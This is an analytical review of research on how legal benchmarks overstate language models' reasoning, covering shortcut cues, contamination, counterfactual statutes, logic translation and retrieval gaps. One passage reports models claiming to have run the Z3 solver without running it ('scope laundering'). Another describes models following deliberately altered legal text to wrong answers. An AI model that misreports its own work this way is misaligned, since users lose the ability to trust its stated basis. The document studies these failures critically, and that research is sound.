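The model that applies the law scores lowest on the original test, so a buyer who chose by overall score would pick one of the phrase matchers. The buyer would probably regret that choice if their clients mostly brought disputes about what a statute means.

A score of 90% on this test also doesn't show how well a model handles conflict cases. The model could have got none of them right, or all 10 of them along with 80 of the 90 core cases. A tester has to label the conflict cases and report them separately, and even then 10 are too few for a precise estimate. If a model gets 5 of 10 right, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 19% to 81%.

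Geirhos and colleagues recommend running a simple program on the same test for comparison. If a language model scores 90% and a program that only matches phrases does too, the model's score is not evidence of legal reasoning. The score also doesn't prove that the model is matching phrases, since a careful lawyer might get 90% as well.

### Hearsay results by type of statement

LegalBench's hearsay task has 94 questions, and Guha and colleagues broke down the results by type of statement. The table adds the answers you would get by applying the crude rule that any remark is hearsay and anything without a remark is not. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are the versions available in mid-2023.

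| Type of statement | Questions | Correct label | Crude rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hearsay | 29 | Hearsay | Right | 97% | 97% |
| Conduct not meant to communicate | 19 | Not hearsay | Right | 100% | 100% |
| Statement made in court | 14 | Not hearsay | Wrong | 57% | 93% |
| Gesture meant to communicate, such as pointing | 12 | Hearsay | Wrong | 33% | 75% |
| Remark not offered to prove its truth | 20 | Not hearsay | Wrong | 25% | 45% |

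These percentages work out to 64 of the 94 questions right for GPT-3.5 (68%) and 78 for GPT-4 (83%). Both models were almost perfect where the crude rule works. Where the rule fails, GPT-3.5 got 17 of 46 right and GPT-4 got 31. A reader can't tell from GPT-4's overall score of 83% that it was wrong on more than half of the remarks not offered to prove their truth.

A surface cue would produce this pattern, but other explanations are possible. Deciding why a party is offering a remark is hard for people too, and some of the labels depend on how a court treats implied statements. Guha and colleagues caution that the groups are too small for rigorous statistics.

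Newer models do much better on this task, at least with good instructions, but their overall scores can still mislead. In *Trace2Policy*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 30 of the 94 questions to develop written instructions and tested them on the other 64. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 79.7% with only the question and 85.9% with instructions that set out the legal test. The researchers then revised the instructions to describe the category of remarks not offered for their truth as narrow, and the score rose to 87.5%.

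That last improvement was a net gain of one question. Haiku 4.5 now got 18 of 19 ordinary hearsay questions right instead of 14, but only 8 of 14 questions about remarks not offered for their truth, down from 13, because it was labeling too many remarks as hearsay. Zha and colleagues noticed the drop because they checked each group of questions separately. A second revision brought the model to 14 of 14 in that group and 93.8% overall. Claude Opus 4.6's score in the same group also fell, from 13 of 14 to 7, before rising to 14. The final scores are probably somewhat inflated, because the first revision drew partly on Opus 4.6's mistakes on the 64 test questions, so those questions were no longer a fresh test.

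*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar problem with an automatic method for improving prompts. The method expanded a one-sentence instruction about hearsay into a detailed procedure for GPT-4.1 Mini. Accuracy rose from 76% to 96% on the questions used to choose the new prompt, but on 49 separate test questions, the number of correct answers only rose from 35 to 36. The model corrected seven of its earlier mistakes and made six new ones, so 13 answers changed between right and wrong, which the totals don't show.

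### Legal-BERT and the square bracket

Researchers found stranger cues in earlier legal models. In *Knowledge is Power*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied Legal-BERT, a small language model pretrained on legal text. It assigns labels to a document and doesn't write out its reasoning. They used it to predict from a description of the facts which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a country had violated. The dataset had about 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

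In one case, editing a single opening square bracket changed the prediction from no violation to violations of five articles. In another, removing the word "the" added a violation of Article 5, which protects liberty. Chen and colleagues also masked words one at a time and measured how much the model's score for the correct label changed. The largest changes came mostly from masking punctuation marks and function words, such as "the".

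Chen and colleagues give an explanation similar to that of Geirhos and colleagues, but specific to legal judgments. A description of a case mixes the facts that determine the judgment with other material, such as grammar and the writer's habits. The model receives only the mixture, so it can learn to predict the judgment from either part. They counted 25 possible patterns of relationships that a model might learn from such data. Eleven could fit the training examples perfectly, but only one of those eleven matches the law. A test set from the same court contains the same writing habits, so testing on it cannot show which of the eleven the model learned.

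Reversals like the one caused by the bracket were rare. The paper states that irrelevant changes alter at least 14.40% of Legal-BERT's judgments, but in its detailed results the figure is below 1% for every type of edit on the human rights cases. Two other models, Longformer and BigBird, changed 14–18% of their predictions when the researchers masked single words, though some of those words may have been relevant to the case. The finding about function words also calls for caution, because Chen and colleagues counted how often each word appeared among the most influential ones, and common words like "the" have more chances to appear. They observed that the influential words followed the same frequency pattern as the training text.

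### Phrases that reveal who won

The most detailed test of a legal shortcut is *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026). Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues collected 33,158 claims from 13,253 published judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. Their systems used a short label for each claim and a summary of the facts to predict whether the worker would win, lose or get some other result, such as an order for more evidence.

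A judge writes the judgment after deciding the case, so a summary based on it may contain a phrase like "claimant failed to", which gives away the result and would not be available to anyone predicting it beforehand. Human annotators found signs of the outcome in about a quarter of the 1,128 test claims, even though the prompt for the summaries was designed to leave outcomes out. Most of the trained classifiers did better on those claims than on the rest.

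Watson and colleagues measured performance with macro-F1, which combines two quantities for each outcome. For wins, precision is the share of the predicted wins that really were wins, and recall is the share of the real wins that the system predicted. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes, here on a scale from 0 to 100. A system can't get a high macro-F1 by always guessing the most common outcome. Workers lost 48.8% of the claims in the full dataset, so a system that always predicted a loss would have that same accuracy. But its F1 would be about 66 for losses and zero for the other two outcomes, for a macro-F1 of 22.

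The best system was a linear classifier. It looks for 5,000 three-word phrases, gives each one a weight for or against each outcome, and adds up the weights. Watson and colleagues asked DeepSeek, a large language model, to pick out the phrases that might reveal the result. It picked 200, or 4% of the total. They then compared four versions of the test:

| Version | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 phrases | 62.27 |
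| Trained on all phrases, with the 200 masked in the test | 60.85 |
| Retrained without the 200 | 61.62 |
| Trained on the 200 alone | 56.07 |

The 200 phrases alone produce most of the score. Using only these phrases, the classifier beat two doctoral students in employment law, who read the same summaries and claim labels and scored about 51. This isn't legal reasoning, because the classifier had no access to the rest of the facts.

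Yet removing the phrases lowers the score very little. The original classifier's macro-F1 fell by 1.42 points when they were removed from the test, and a retrained classifier's fell by only 0.65. If macro-F1 were plain accuracy, 0.65 points would be about seven of the 1,128 claims. The two results are compatible because a summary that says "claimant failed to" probably contains other wording that points to a loss, and a classifier can learn to use that wording when the phrase is gone.

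The experiment can't establish that models extract "genuine legal signals" once the giveaways are gone, although Watson and colleagues take the retrained score as a sign that they can. The retrained classifier still only adds up weights for three-word phrases, so it may now rely on different surface cues. Some of the remaining phrases may also reveal the outcome, because it was hard to agree on which ones do. A law professor and a doctoral candidate checked a sample of 30 phrases and agreed on 73% of them. DeepSeek's choices matched the candidate's 67% of the time and the professor's 53% of the time.

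The phrase "unauthorised deduction from", which is on DeepSeek's list, illustrates the disagreement. The classifier treated it as a strong sign that the worker would win. But unlawful deduction from wages is a type of claim, so a worker could use the phrase before any hearing. It may predict a win because such claims often succeed, which would make it an ordinary surface cue rather than a leak from the judgment.

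The researchers ran all of these interventions on the linear classifier. DeepSeek also predicted outcomes directly, scoring 47 without examples and 54 with five, but the researchers did not repeat the masking experiments on it. The results therefore don't show how much a large language model would depend on the same phrases. A large language model's scores would also be harder to interpret, because the judgments are public and the model may have read some of them during training.

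## Do models apply the rule they are given or the rule they have seen most often?

A model given a legal rule in its prompt can apply that rule or answer from the version it met most often in training. Ordinary test questions don't show which it did, because the rule in the prompt is usually the common one. US states often settle the same legal question in different ways, so a tester can separate the two behaviors by writing counterfactual pairs in which only the state's rule differs.

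### Common, rare and invented rules

Doyle and Tucker's *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tests whether models apply the rule they are given or the one they have seen most often. It covers three areas of law: damages (the money a court awards for a loss), hearsay, and noncompete agreements (in which employees promise not to work for a competitor after they leave). Each area has 8 to 12 sets of simple facts whose outcome depends on which rule applies. The prompt supplies a majority rule that most states follow, a minority rule that only a few follow, or a hypothetical rule that no state has adopted.

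Most states enforce a noncompete agreement if its length and area are reasonable, while California enforces almost none. Suppose an engineer promises not to work for a rival in the same city for six months, then breaks that promise. Her former employer would probably win under the majority rule and lose under California's. A tester could also invent a rule, such as one that makes the agreement binding only if two witnesses signed it. A model that applies whatever rule is in the prompt should apply all three about equally well.

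The models did best with majority rules, worse with hypothetical rules, and worst with minority rules. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain this order, because the models should then have done worst with the hypothetical rules, which no court applies. Doyle and Tucker suggest that a common rule can also interfere with an uncommon one that contradicts it. The table compares the order that each explanation predicts.

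| What drives the answer | Expected order, best to worst |
|---|---|
| The rule in the prompt | All three equal |
| Familiarity with the rule | Majority, minority, hypothetical |
| Equal interference with both uncommon rules | Majority, then the other two level |
| Stronger interference with real minority rules | Majority, hypothetical, minority |

Only the last row matches the results, which needs explaining because a hypothetical rule also contradicts the majority rule. One possibility is that judgments and textbooks often discuss the majority and minority rules together in similar language, so a question about one leads the model to the answer for the other. An invented condition about witnesses wouldn't appear in those discussions, and its oddness may make the model rely more on the prompt. Alternatively, the hypothetical rules may just have been easier to apply, since whoever invents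 a rule can make it as clear as they like.

The test is also small, with 8 to 12 sets of facts in each area, so one answer moves a model's score there by about 8 to 13 percentage points. The abstract doesn't include model names or percentages, so we can't tell from it how large the gaps are. Doyle and Tucker conclude that benchmarks built on common legal materials probably overstate how well models reason. They favor testing models with hypothetical rules, which are hard to memorize. This also resembles how law schools test students.

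*Place Matters* (2025) provides some evidence that familiarity matters. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini answered comparable legal problems set in Los Angeles, London and Sydney, and they invented legal facts at significantly different rates depending on the city. But that study tested what the models remembered, whereas Doyle and Tucker put the rule in the prompt.

Newer models have had similar difficulty with the rules of a game. Co and Konuganti, in *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on a chess variant in which a capture also blows up the neighboring pieces. They chose 200 positions where the best move in ordinary chess is a severe blunder in the variant, much like conflict cases in law. In the same positions, the models' moves lowered their chance of winning 2.1 to 4.6 times as much under the variant's rules as under ordinary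 ones. More reasoning effort narrowed the gap. The result is consistent with unfamiliarity as well as interference, since a person who had rarely played the variant would also do worse at it.

In contrast, *Silicon Formalism* (2026) reports that a GPT model deciding which state's law governed an accident followed the law in every instance, whichever state's court was hearing the case.

### Has the model already seen the test?

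A high score can also come from contamination, where a model's training data contains the test questions or close copies of them. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes this problem in research on how people apply rules. One question concerns a rule against wearing shoes in an apartment, which exists to keep the floor clean. Somebody walks in wearing brand new shoes, which violates the text of the rule but not its purpose. Earlier studies had found very high correlations between models' answers to such questions and people's. But the questions were already on the open web, so the models may have been reproducing patterns from their training data.

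Researchers have tried several ways around this. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) disguises the citations in questions about court holdings, which makes it harder for a model to recognize a case by name. *OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) generates new questions on demand from bankruptcy statutes that let debtors protect property up to a dollar limit.

In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure contamination and then remove it. They used SARA, a public dataset from 2020 that pairs sections of US tax law with short stories about imaginary taxpayers. In 276 questions, the model must decide whether a claim is true or false given the statute and the story. In another 100, it must calculate how much tax somebody owes.

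In the contamination quiz, a model must pick which of five options exactly matches an entry in SARA. In the published example, four options describe a taxpayer called Alice and her exemption for 2015. They mean the same thing and differ only in small word choices, such as "other" or "additional" and "for" or "during". The fifth option is "None of the provided options". A model that has never seen the entry should have little basis for choosing among the four.

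Models tend to favor certain positions in a list, so the researchers first ran the quiz with four reworded versions and no original. This showed which letters a model rarely picked, and they then put the original in those positions. The contamination score is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is how often the model picks the original, and *p*ₑ is how often it picks the same position when the original is absent. For example, if a model chose option C 10% of the time without the original and 91% of the time with it, *κ* would be (0.91 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 0.90.

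The scores ranged from about 25% for GPT-4o to more than 90% for Gemini 3 Pro, and newer models generally scored higher. These scores may exaggerate how much the newer models had memorized. Because the other versions all derive from the original, the original may read a little more naturally or share the most words with the rest, and a careful reader might pick it without having seen it before. The researchers gave the model that wrote the rewordings long instructions to prevent this, but one result suggests that the problem remained. GPT-5.2 scored 64–67% with low reasoning effort and 67–73% with medium effort, although its training data was the same. Perhaps extra reasoning helps a model remember the original, but it could equally help the model work out which option is the original.

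### New numbers in the statute and the story

A model can recognize a question and still reason its way to the answer, so Kordjamshidi and colleagues also altered the questions. In one version they changed only numbers in the statute, in another they changed only the numbers in the taxpayers' stories, by up to 30%, and in a third they did both. They always included the statute in the prompt and told the model to treat it as controlling "even if it differs from your own knowledge".

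The table gives the results for 100 true-or-false questions that require calculation. The models answered directly, without other software. All of them are older than the strongest models of late 2026.

| Model | Contamination score | Original | New statute | New stories | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91–92% | 99% | 84% | 86% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78–82% | 95% | 84% | 86% | 71% |
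| GPT-5.2 | 67–73% | 96% | 83% | 83% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60–63% | 95% | 84% | 83% | 85% |
| o4-mini | 57–64% | 97% | 85% | 85% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56–61% | 98% | 85% | 84% | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 | 47–57% | 97% | 84% | 85% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | Not reported | 98% | 85% | 85% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31–37% | 80% | 81% | 82% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 25–29% | 80% | 81% | 80% | 80% |

GPT-5's score fell from 98% to 85% when the statute changed, and to 73% when the stories changed as well. GPT-4.1's score did not fall. Kordjamshidi and colleagues take the declines as evidence that contamination had inflated the original scores, and note that the two models with the lowest contamination scores were the least affected. The stronger models fit this account less well. When both the statute and the stories changed, Claude Opus 4 lost only 10 points, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro each lost 24, even though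 GPT-5.1's contamination score was little more than half of Gemini 3 Pro's.

Another 172 true-or-false questions, such as whether somebody counts as a dependent, need no calculation. When a language model paraphrased the stories in these questions without changing their meaning, the average accuracy of 12 models went from 88.8% to 88.2%, and none lost more than three percentage points. This is evidence against a simple dependence on exact wording, at least on this dataset, though in other experiments rewording has changed answers. It is weaker evidence against reliance on statutory phrases, because if the paraphrases kept a term such as "dependent", a model that relied on the term would do as well as before.

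### What the drop measures

Changing a number in a tax statute tests whether a model uses the figure it is given, but not whether it can decide what a word covers. A model could apply every altered tax rate correctly and still decide, contrary to the Supreme Court in *Yates*, that "tangible object" in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers a fish.

Some of the altered questions may also be harder for reasons unrelated to memory. In the versions with new stories, the false claims are only about 1–5% away from the right amount. If Alice owes $14,000, for example, a false claim might put her tax at $14,400, and a model that made a small calculation error could accept it. Kordjamshidi and colleagues don't report how far off the false claims in the original questions were. If they were further off, the same error would have been less likely to lead to a wrong answer there.

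Changing only the statute can upset the balance between true and false claims. If a higher rate raises Alice's tax to $14,700, the claim that she owes $14,000 becomes false, while a claim that was already false will usually stay false. The version with the new statute therefore probably has more false claims than the original, but the paper doesn't report how many claims of each kind it has.

Working out how much a model relied on memory requires knowing how many of the correct answers flipped when the statute changed. If a share *f* of them flipped and the model repeated the old answer to a share *m* of those questions, its accuracy would fall by *f* × *m*, assuming it made no other new mistakes. GPT-5's accuracy fell 13 points. Under the same assumption, it repeated the old answer to about a quarter of the affected questions if half of the answers flipped, and to nearly all of them if only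 15% flipped.

Something other than memory seems to have affected the scores. Nine models got at least 95% on the original questions, and all nine got between 83% and 85% with the new statute. Their contamination scores, where the paper reports them, run from about 47% to 92%, so memory should have hurt some of them much more than others. It seems more likely that most of these models missed the same 15 or so questions, either because those questions were hard or because the answer key did not fit the text of the statute.

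The questions that require a tax amount as the answer are a useful check because they contain no claim to accept or reject, and the model's answer must be correct to the dollar.

| Tax amounts answered correctly | Original | New statute | New stories | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 77% | 76% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42% | 49% | 38% | 32% |
| Average of 12 models | 58% | 56% | 53% | 50% |

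A model that recited the old amounts would get every question affected by the change wrong. GPT-5 lost only three points with the new statute, so it was mostly applying the rule in the prompt. When only the statute changed, scores fell by about two points on average, and three of the 12 models improved. Claude Opus 4 was the main exception, falling from 49% to 30%. Kordjamshidi and colleagues describe the declines on these questions as sharp, which doesn't fit the small average decline from changing the statute alone.

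None of this explains why GPT-5 scored 73% on the true-or-false questions when both the statute and the stories changed, while GPT-4.1 scored 84%. GPT-5 calculated more than twice as many tax amounts correctly as GPT-4.1 under the same two changes, so poor arithmetic is not the reason. GPT-5 may have remembered the old verdicts, or the answer key may contain errors that a more careful model is more likely to contradict. The altered dataset is public, so a tax lawyer could check the disputed answers.

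### Translating the case into logic

Kordjamshidi and colleagues propose to stop relying on the model to apply the rule. They use Prolog, a programming language in which a program consists of facts and rules and the software derives what follows from them. The method has three parts:

1. The model reads the taxpayer's story and writes it as Prolog facts, for example that a marriage took place on a certain date and that Alice and Bob were the people who married.
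2. The facts go into a program that already contains the tax statute, which human experts have written out as Prolog rules.
3. The Prolog software works out whether the claim is true or how much tax is due.

With this method, GPT-5 got 95% of the 100 true-or-false questions right in the original version and in all three altered ones. Changing both the statute and the stories lowered the 12 models' average score from 94% to 92%, compared with a fall from 93% to 78% when the models answered directly. Models that were weak at arithmetic gained the most. GPT-4o, for example, went from 10% to 82% on the original tax amounts.

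The comparison favors Prolog somewhat, because the researchers also used Prolog to compute the answers to the altered questions. If the written statute and the Prolog rules disagreed anywhere, a model that read the statute correctly would be marked wrong, while the Prolog method would not. People did check the altered rules by hand for such mismatches. Accuracy with Prolog also sometimes fell when the questions or statute changed. On tax amounts, o4-mini with Prolog dropped from 85% to around 70% in all the altered versions. When only the statute changed, the 12 models lost an average of about three points on tax amounts with Prolog, slightly more than they lost by answering directly.

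On the 172 questions that need no calculation, all 12 models did worse with Prolog than without it. GPT-5 scored 81% with Prolog and 90% without it. These questions are the closest in SARA to statutory interpretation, and they show where the method is weak, because somebody still has to decide which facts to write down. In the constructed case of Cole, who kept a pistol in his locked trunk, a model that writes the fact "Cole uses a firearm" has already made the mistake, and Prolog would validly derive his guilt from that fact.

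Translation can still be useful if the system declines to answer when its program fails a check. Kordjamshidi and colleagues cite earlier results by Jurayj and colleagues on SARA's tax amounts. When GPT-5 answered directly, it was right 76% of the time and wrong 24%. When it used Prolog with human-written rules, it was right 50% of the time, wrong 2%, and gave no answer for the rest. A taxpayer who faces a penalty for a wrong figure might well prefer the Prolog version if a human expert can handle the cases it leaves unanswered.

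Real contracts are harder to translate into formal logic than SARA's short stories. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) took clauses from confidentiality agreements and asked whether a statement followed from the clause, contradicted it, or did neither. The models translated both the clause and the statement. A program called Z3 and the model that wrote the translation then judged it separately.

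| Model | Model reads the plain text | Model judges the translation | Z3 judges the translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Z3 did worse than the model's own judgment in every row. For two of the models, it scored below the 48% that always giving the most common answer would get. Z3 makes no logical mistakes about the formulas it receives, so the errors came mainly from the translations, which were often incomplete or wrong.

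Formal logic also requires every assumption to be stated explicitly. One agreement covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded". A lawyer would probably agree that this includes information shared in conversation, but in strict logic that follows only with the added premise that speaking is a form of disclosure. Wang and colleagues marked the answers by the strict standard. When they relabeled an existing dataset to fit it, 71 statements previously labeled as following from their clauses no longer qualified.

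For the higher scores in the middle column, the prompt told the models to reach their classification by running the solver, but all five sometimes reported a result without running it, and that result did not match what Z3 would have returned. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering" because the conclusion appears to rest on formal logic but does not. A lawyer using such a system should therefore ask for the solver's own output and compare the translated facts with the contract.

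## What happens when a model sees the statute but not the cases that interpret it?

In the tax experiments, the prompt contained all the law the model needed. A legal research tool has to find the law first, and it may find a statute but miss the court decision that limits it. The model then has accurate text but will reach a wrong answer if it reads that text literally.

Such tools usually work by retrieval. The software splits a library of legal texts into passages and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents roughly what the passage is about. It converts the user's question the same way, then adds the passages with the closest embeddings to the prompt. These passages are on a similar subject but do not necessarily control the answer.

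Suppose a user asks whether a skipper broke the statute in *Yates* by throwing undersized lobsters overboard. The statute would probably rank high in the search results. But *Yates* is a long opinion, and the passage with the holding may discuss recording information without mentioning fishing. If that passage falls below the cutoff, the model gets only the statute, whose wording doesn't show that the Supreme Court narrowed its meaning in 2015. The same thing happens if the library contains no court decisions or predates the relevant one.

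Statutes can also depend on other written rules. Chae, Yeom and colleagues, in *Evaluating Structure-Aware Retrieval and Safety in Statute-Centric Legal QA*, studied fire-safety regulations, where one answer may require material from several linked documents. Conventional retrieval failed to collect this material, and models often invented content when the context was incomplete.

### A test with the controlling case withheld

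*Reasoning Over Recall* (Kannan Murugapandian, 2026) created this gap on purpose. The study tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all older than the strongest models of late 2026, on 239 questions from LegalBench: 94 about hearsay, 95 about how distinctive a trademark is, and 50 about whether a court had power over a particular defendant.

The models answered every question with no legal text and again with retrieved text. In the second condition, the software blocked a controlling authority and gave the model the *k* passages closest to the question from the rest of the library. On hearsay, for example, the software could retrieve Rules 801 to 803 of the Federal Rules of Evidence but not the Supreme Court's decision in *Crawford v. Washington*.

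Each model also answered under three instructions for interpreting the law, for a total of 239 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 4,302 trials. According to Murugapandian's *Technical Setup of "Reasoning Over Recall"*, the "textualist" instruction was to interpret the law strictly by its ordinary meaning and ignore intent or consequences. The "purposivist" instruction was to advance the law's broader purpose, and the "legal realist" instruction was to put real-world impact and fairness above rigid rules.

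Accuracy was 87% with no text and 78% with the statute alone. Murugapandian calls the effect "statutory myopia" and argues that the text in the prompt overrides what the model already knows about the cases. The 87% is an "ensemble" figure, higher than any single model's score. *Judgement Day* (2026), Murugapandian's slides on the same experiment, gives each model's results: GPT-5 fell from 86% to 78%, DeepSeek R1 from 85% to 76%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 81% to 75%.

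Almost all of the loss came from the hearsay task, where accuracy fell from 77% to 56%, a net loss of about 20 questions out of 94. Accuracy fell by two points on jurisdiction, or one question out of 50, and did not change on trademarks. The study includes no significance tests, but the drop on hearsay is unlikely to be chance, so something about the retrieved text probably hurt the models on that task.

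The size of the loss also depended on the instructions. Models told to reason as textualists lost the most, up to 12.1 points for DeepSeek R1. Among models told to reason as legal realists, the smallest loss was 3.8 points, for Gemini. The textualist instruction is cruder than real textualism, and a model told to follow ordinary meaning and ignore consequences may well give more weight to whatever text is in the prompt.

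### Does *Crawford* explain the hearsay result?

Rule 803 lists kinds of hearsay that courts can admit. One is an excited utterance, a remark someone makes about a startling event while still under the stress of it.

*Crawford* (2004) adds a constitutional limit. When Michael Crawford was tried in Washington State for stabbing a man, his wife did not testify, and prosecutors instead played a recording of her statement to the police. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the Sixth Amendment gives a criminal defendant the right to confront the witnesses against him. Prosecutors can't use a "testimonial" statement, such as an answer to police questioning, to prove what it asserts unless the witness is unavailable and the defendant has had a chance to cross-examine her. This applies even when an exception in the rules of evidence would allow the statement.

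Murugapandian's explanation is that models given no legal text relied on *Crawford* from their training and excluded the evidence, but with Rule 803 in the prompt, they applied its exception and admitted the evidence without taking *Crawford* into account.

LegalBench's hearsay questions don't test admissibility. According to Hazy Research's *hearsay*, the official page for the task, the label records only whether the evidence meets the definition of hearsay, and the task ignores the exceptions. *FramingQA* (2026), a later benchmark that reuses the 94 questions, also ignores them, on the advice of its legal annotators. An excited utterance offered to prove its truth is therefore labeled "yes", regardless of whether Rule 803 would admit it or *Crawford* would exclude it. *Crawford* restricts how prosecutors may use some hearsay but doesn't affect what counts as hearsay, so forgetting it can't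 by itself make an answer to these questions wrong.

A mismatch between the question and the label might explain the fall better. Murugapandian describes the hearsay task as deciding whether evidence is admissible. If the prompts did too, a model that found an exception in Rule 803 could reasonably answer that the evidence is admissible, and the scoring software would compare that answer with a label for a different question. The posts and slides quote the instructions about interpretation but not the task description, so it is unclear whether this happened. It would be worth checking the full prompts and the models' written reasoning before relying on the *Crawford* explanation.

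Models sometimes confuse an exception to the hearsay rule with the definition of hearsay. Zha and colleagues, who worked with the same questions, noticed models treating remarks about a speaker's state of mind as if they were not hearsay, though many are hearsay that Rule 803 admits. With revised instructions that corrected this point among others, Kimi K2.5 got 18 of 19 ordinary hearsay questions right, up from 11.

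Rule 801 could have caused errors as well. Indiana University's *Rule 801. Exclusions from Hearsay* shows that part (d) classifies certain statements as "not hearsay", including an opposing party's own statement, even if they fit the general definition. LegalBench uses only the general definition. *Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting* (2025) discusses a LegalBench question in which Martin smiled and nodded when a police officer asked whether he had punched James. Under LegalBench's definition, the nod is hearsay if a party offers it to prove the punch. But if Martin is the defendant and the prosecutor offers the nod against him, it is not hearsay under Rule 801(d), so a model that applied the whole rule could be marked wrong for a correct answer.

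Both explanations predict that the retrieved rules would push models toward answering "not hearsay". With the rules in their prompts, the models scored 56%, the same as a program that gave that answer to all 94 questions and got 53 right. This match is only weak evidence for the prediction. A breakdown of the results by type of statement would show whether the errors went in that direction.

Murugapandian audited 25 of the hearsay failures by hand and judged that the retrieved text was not relevant enough to the question in 40% of them and was relevant but incomplete in the other 60%.

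The experiment also had no condition in which the models received both the rules and *Crawford*. If the missing case caused the errors, adding it should remove them. Without that comparison, the loss could come from the rules themselves, from irrelevant passages or from the longer prompt.

Zha and colleagues' results count against the idea that leaving out *Crawford* is enough to lower accuracy. Their first instruction sheet set out Rule 801's three-part test and some common patterns, and their description of it doesn't mention *Crawford*. On 64 of the hearsay questions, the sheet raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 53 to 57 and lowered Kimi K2.5's from 51 to 49. Claude Haiku 4.5 also improved. A short sheet is easier to use than the raw text of three rules, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

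The jurisdiction questions are a fairer test of the theory because their answers depend on case law. They rely on the Supreme Court's "minimum contacts" test, which concerns how closely a defendant is connected to the state. Yet the models lost only one question in 50. Murugapandian suggests that the test is so famous that retrieval couldn't displace it, which is plausible. If so, the danger would lie in less familiar precedents, which no task in the experiment isolates.

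This single-author study of three tasks provides good evidence that retrieving rules can lower a model's score, but much weaker evidence that a missing precedent caused the drop.

In another setting, statutes without cases helped a little. Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBam*, had models write full legal opinions on 81 practice cases for the German state examination in public law. They tried eight ways of retrieving statutes with seven models, and the largest gain was 4.1 points out of 100. When they supplied nearly all the provisions cited in the reference solutions, every model improved by 2 to 6 points. German public law relies more on codes than American evidence law does, so missing cases may matter less there.

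### When the supplied text is false

There is more support for the broader claim that text in a prompt can displace a model's own knowledge. In another of Zha and colleagues' experiments, models decided claims about damaged parcels at a Chinese logistics company. Giving them a first draft of written rules lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy from 82.7% to 74.1% and Haiku 4.5's from 84.2% to 77.0%, but raised Kimi K2.5's from 50.4% to 73.2%. Zha and colleagues think the stronger models deferred to the rules even where their own judgment was better.

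Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, tested deference to legal text more directly. With a language model's help, they wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one act of European Union law affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. The models being tested answered with no documents, with the two real acts, and with altered versions of those acts.

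A language model produced the altered versions by changing details such as effective dates, the scope of a rule or which provision takes priority. The changes pointed toward a wrong answer without stating it. The prompt explicitly allowed the models being tested to disregard context that seemed incomplete, irrelevant or misleading. For comparison, the researchers ran a similar test with medical exam questions.

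| Model | Law, no text | Law, true text | Law, misleading text | Medicine, no text | Medicine, misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 18.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 84.1% | 54.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% | 80.7% | 51.5% |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% | 67.6% | 13.0% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% | 67.3% | 18.9% |
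| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 62.6% | 11.9% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% | 64.1% | 11.0% |

Six of the seven models scored below 25% when given misleading legal text. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so the models were following the text to the wrong option rather than just getting confused. Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer 70.5% of the questions from memory, but it got at least four fifths of those wrong when given the altered documents. Partial changes also lowered accuracy a lot. With only a fifth of the context altered, GPT-OSS 20B got about 36% right.

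Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models are especially fragile in law. Their results support this for the two GPT-OSS models, which resisted misleading medical text much better than misleading legal text, but four of the other five models did worse in medicine. They also report that larger models are easier to mislead, but the two sizes of GPT-OSS scored almost the same in law, and the larger Qwen model did slightly better than the smaller one.

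Whether following the altered text is a mistake depends on the instructions. In Kordjamshidi and colleagues' tax experiments, the altered statute was controlling, but here the correct answer came from the real law. When a regulation contains an unfamiliar date, a model often has no way to determine whether somebody falsified it or the legislature amended it.

A statute retrieved without its precedents is also a milder problem than a document designed to deceive, because its text is genuine. The experiment covers legislation and not court decisions, so it doesn't measure how much harm a missing precedent does. Still, its results make it risky to assume that a model will correct a misleading source from memory.

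### How often models cite cases

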